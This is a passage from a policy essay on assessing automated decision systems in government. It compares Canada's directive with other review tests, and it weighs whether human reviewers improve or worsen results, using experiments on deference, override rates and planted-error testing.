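The three tests divide the work unevenly.

| | Accountability | Context | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive and questionnaire | Makes a senior official responsible, and requires reasons and a way to challenge the decision | Requires a person at the higher levels, but not proof that she can see what the data omit | Requires notice and publication, and gives credit for consultation |
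| Seven objections | Cover whether people can contest a decision, but not who must answer for it | Cover poor targets, mismatched data and the limits of prediction | Hardly cover it |
| Validity questions | Produce a record of the team's reasoning, but nobody outside has to judge it | Cover the gap between the data and what matters | Don't cover it |

A department could sensibly use more than one of these tests. The researchers' questions are more useful at the start, when it has spent nothing and can still choose a different project. The Canadian rules matter more once it has decided to go ahead, because they determine who is responsible and what people will be told.

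None of the tests handles trust well. Canadian departments get credit for consulting people and recording how they dealt with any concerns, but they don't have to stop if the people they consult object. Amsterdam's Participation Council told the city to drop its model, and a Canadian department given the same advice could presumably still get some of the credit. That is partly reasonable, because a small committee shouldn't automatically be able to veto a government program. But a department that intends to go ahead regardless of objections should tell people so before consulting them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends involving affected groups in consultations on expert review where possible, which might give them more influence over how the reviewers examine the system.

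None of the three tests would easily have caught the complaint against England's 2020 grades, which was that a pupil's grade depended on other people's exams. A team could have answered the questions about data and accuracy fairly well without asking whether pupils would accept such a grade. To find out, Ofqual would have had to explain the formula to some pupils before results day and listen to their responses.

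### Can the person in the loop do the job?

The usual remedy for a doubtful system is to have a person check its output, and Canada relies on this at the levels where the most could go wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns that merely adding a human doesn't ensure better results. It also says institutions shouldn't use the human to deflect accountability for the system.

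The deeper objection is that people often can't do what these rules require. To supervise a system well, an official has to notice when it is wrong, leave it alone when it is right, and do both all day at the speed that justified buying the system. She may have no more information than the system had, and she may never learn which of her corrections were mistakes. Relying on her to catch the errors can make a department more willing to use a bad system, and she gets blamed for the errors she misses.

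Reviewing is demanding because a reviewer can introduce more errors than she fixes. Suppose a system produces 1,000 results, of which 50 are wrong. The reviewer fixes half of the wrong ones but also mistakenly changes 3% of the 950 that were right. She removes 25 errors and adds about 29, so the department would have done slightly better without her. If the system had got 100 results wrong, she would have removed 50 errors and added 27, a real improvement. A reviewer who improves the results of a poor system will therefore worsen those of a good one, unless she becomes more careful about what she changes as the system improves.

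The department may still have reason to keep her. She may be better at catching the most harmful errors, and an applicant may need someone to talk to. But her presence isn't evidence that the results are safe, and a department that relies on her should know her two numbers.

The evidence that officials simply defer to software is mixed. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments that tested this in the Netherlands. Participants got a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that should have made them doubt it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in the first experiment, with 605 people, the second, with 904 people, or the third, with 1,345 civil servants.

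In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction, whether from an algorithm or an expert, when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. If officials do this at work, human review could make a biased system worse, because they would correct its mistakes about some groups but not others.

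The civil servants didn't show this pattern, but they took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, when officials had been hearing a lot about discrimination and algorithms. The researchers suspect that this made them more careful, so it is unclear how they would behave at another time.

These experiments show that participants didn't trust an algorithm more than an expert, but not that people check either one enough. An official who accepts whatever an expert or a computer tells her would look unbiased in this comparison. A single imaginary case is also much easier to think about than the eightieth real case of the day.

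In working systems, people seem to defer to algorithms more in some jobs than in others. Pittsburgh's call workers resisted many of their tool's mistakes, whereas the bail judges in Albright's study became more lenient when the algorithm recommended leniency. A department can't tell from the literature how much its own staff will defer.

The law gives little guidance on how much human checking is enough. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) consulted on the question in 2025, and its *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) acknowledges that nobody has yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful. It quotes researchers who found little help in the few court decisions on the subject.

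### Counting overrides and asking for reasons

Departments can at least keep records. The Canadian draft would require them to document every time a person overrides the system, along with complaints and unexpected effects, and to use what they learn to correct problems.

An override rate is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. If officials change 1% of results, the system may be excellent, or the officials may not be checking carefully. A rate of 30% may mean that the system is poor or that officials dislike it. A department could learn more by having other officials decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's output. If these officials disagree with the system in 12% of cases while the usual reviewers override it in 1%, the usual reviewers are probably deferring to it.

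Which cases reviewers change also matters. An override rate of 5% could come from a sensible exception for people with fast-moving diseases, or from favors for applicants who know how to complain.

Written reasons help with this because someone can read them and check whether an exception makes sense. But if officials have to write a paragraph when they disagree with the system and can click a button when they agree, the department is encouraging them to agree. On a busy Friday, an officer who thinks Grace's case is borderline will probably click the button. A fairer rule would require a sentence of reasons for every refusal, whether or not it follows the system, and for a random sample of other decisions. The sentence should mention something specific to the case, since "I agree with the assessment" would fit any case.

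A department can also plant errors to test its reviewers before relying on them, just as planted errors could show whether arbitrators question their drafts. If officials working at their normal speed catch four errors in ten and wrongly change one correct result in fifty, the department can work out whether their review makes the decisions better or worse. If it makes them worse, the department could allow more time per case, show the officials information the system doesn't have, or have them decide before seeing the system's result. If none of that works, the department shouldn't give human review as its reason for thinking the system is safe.
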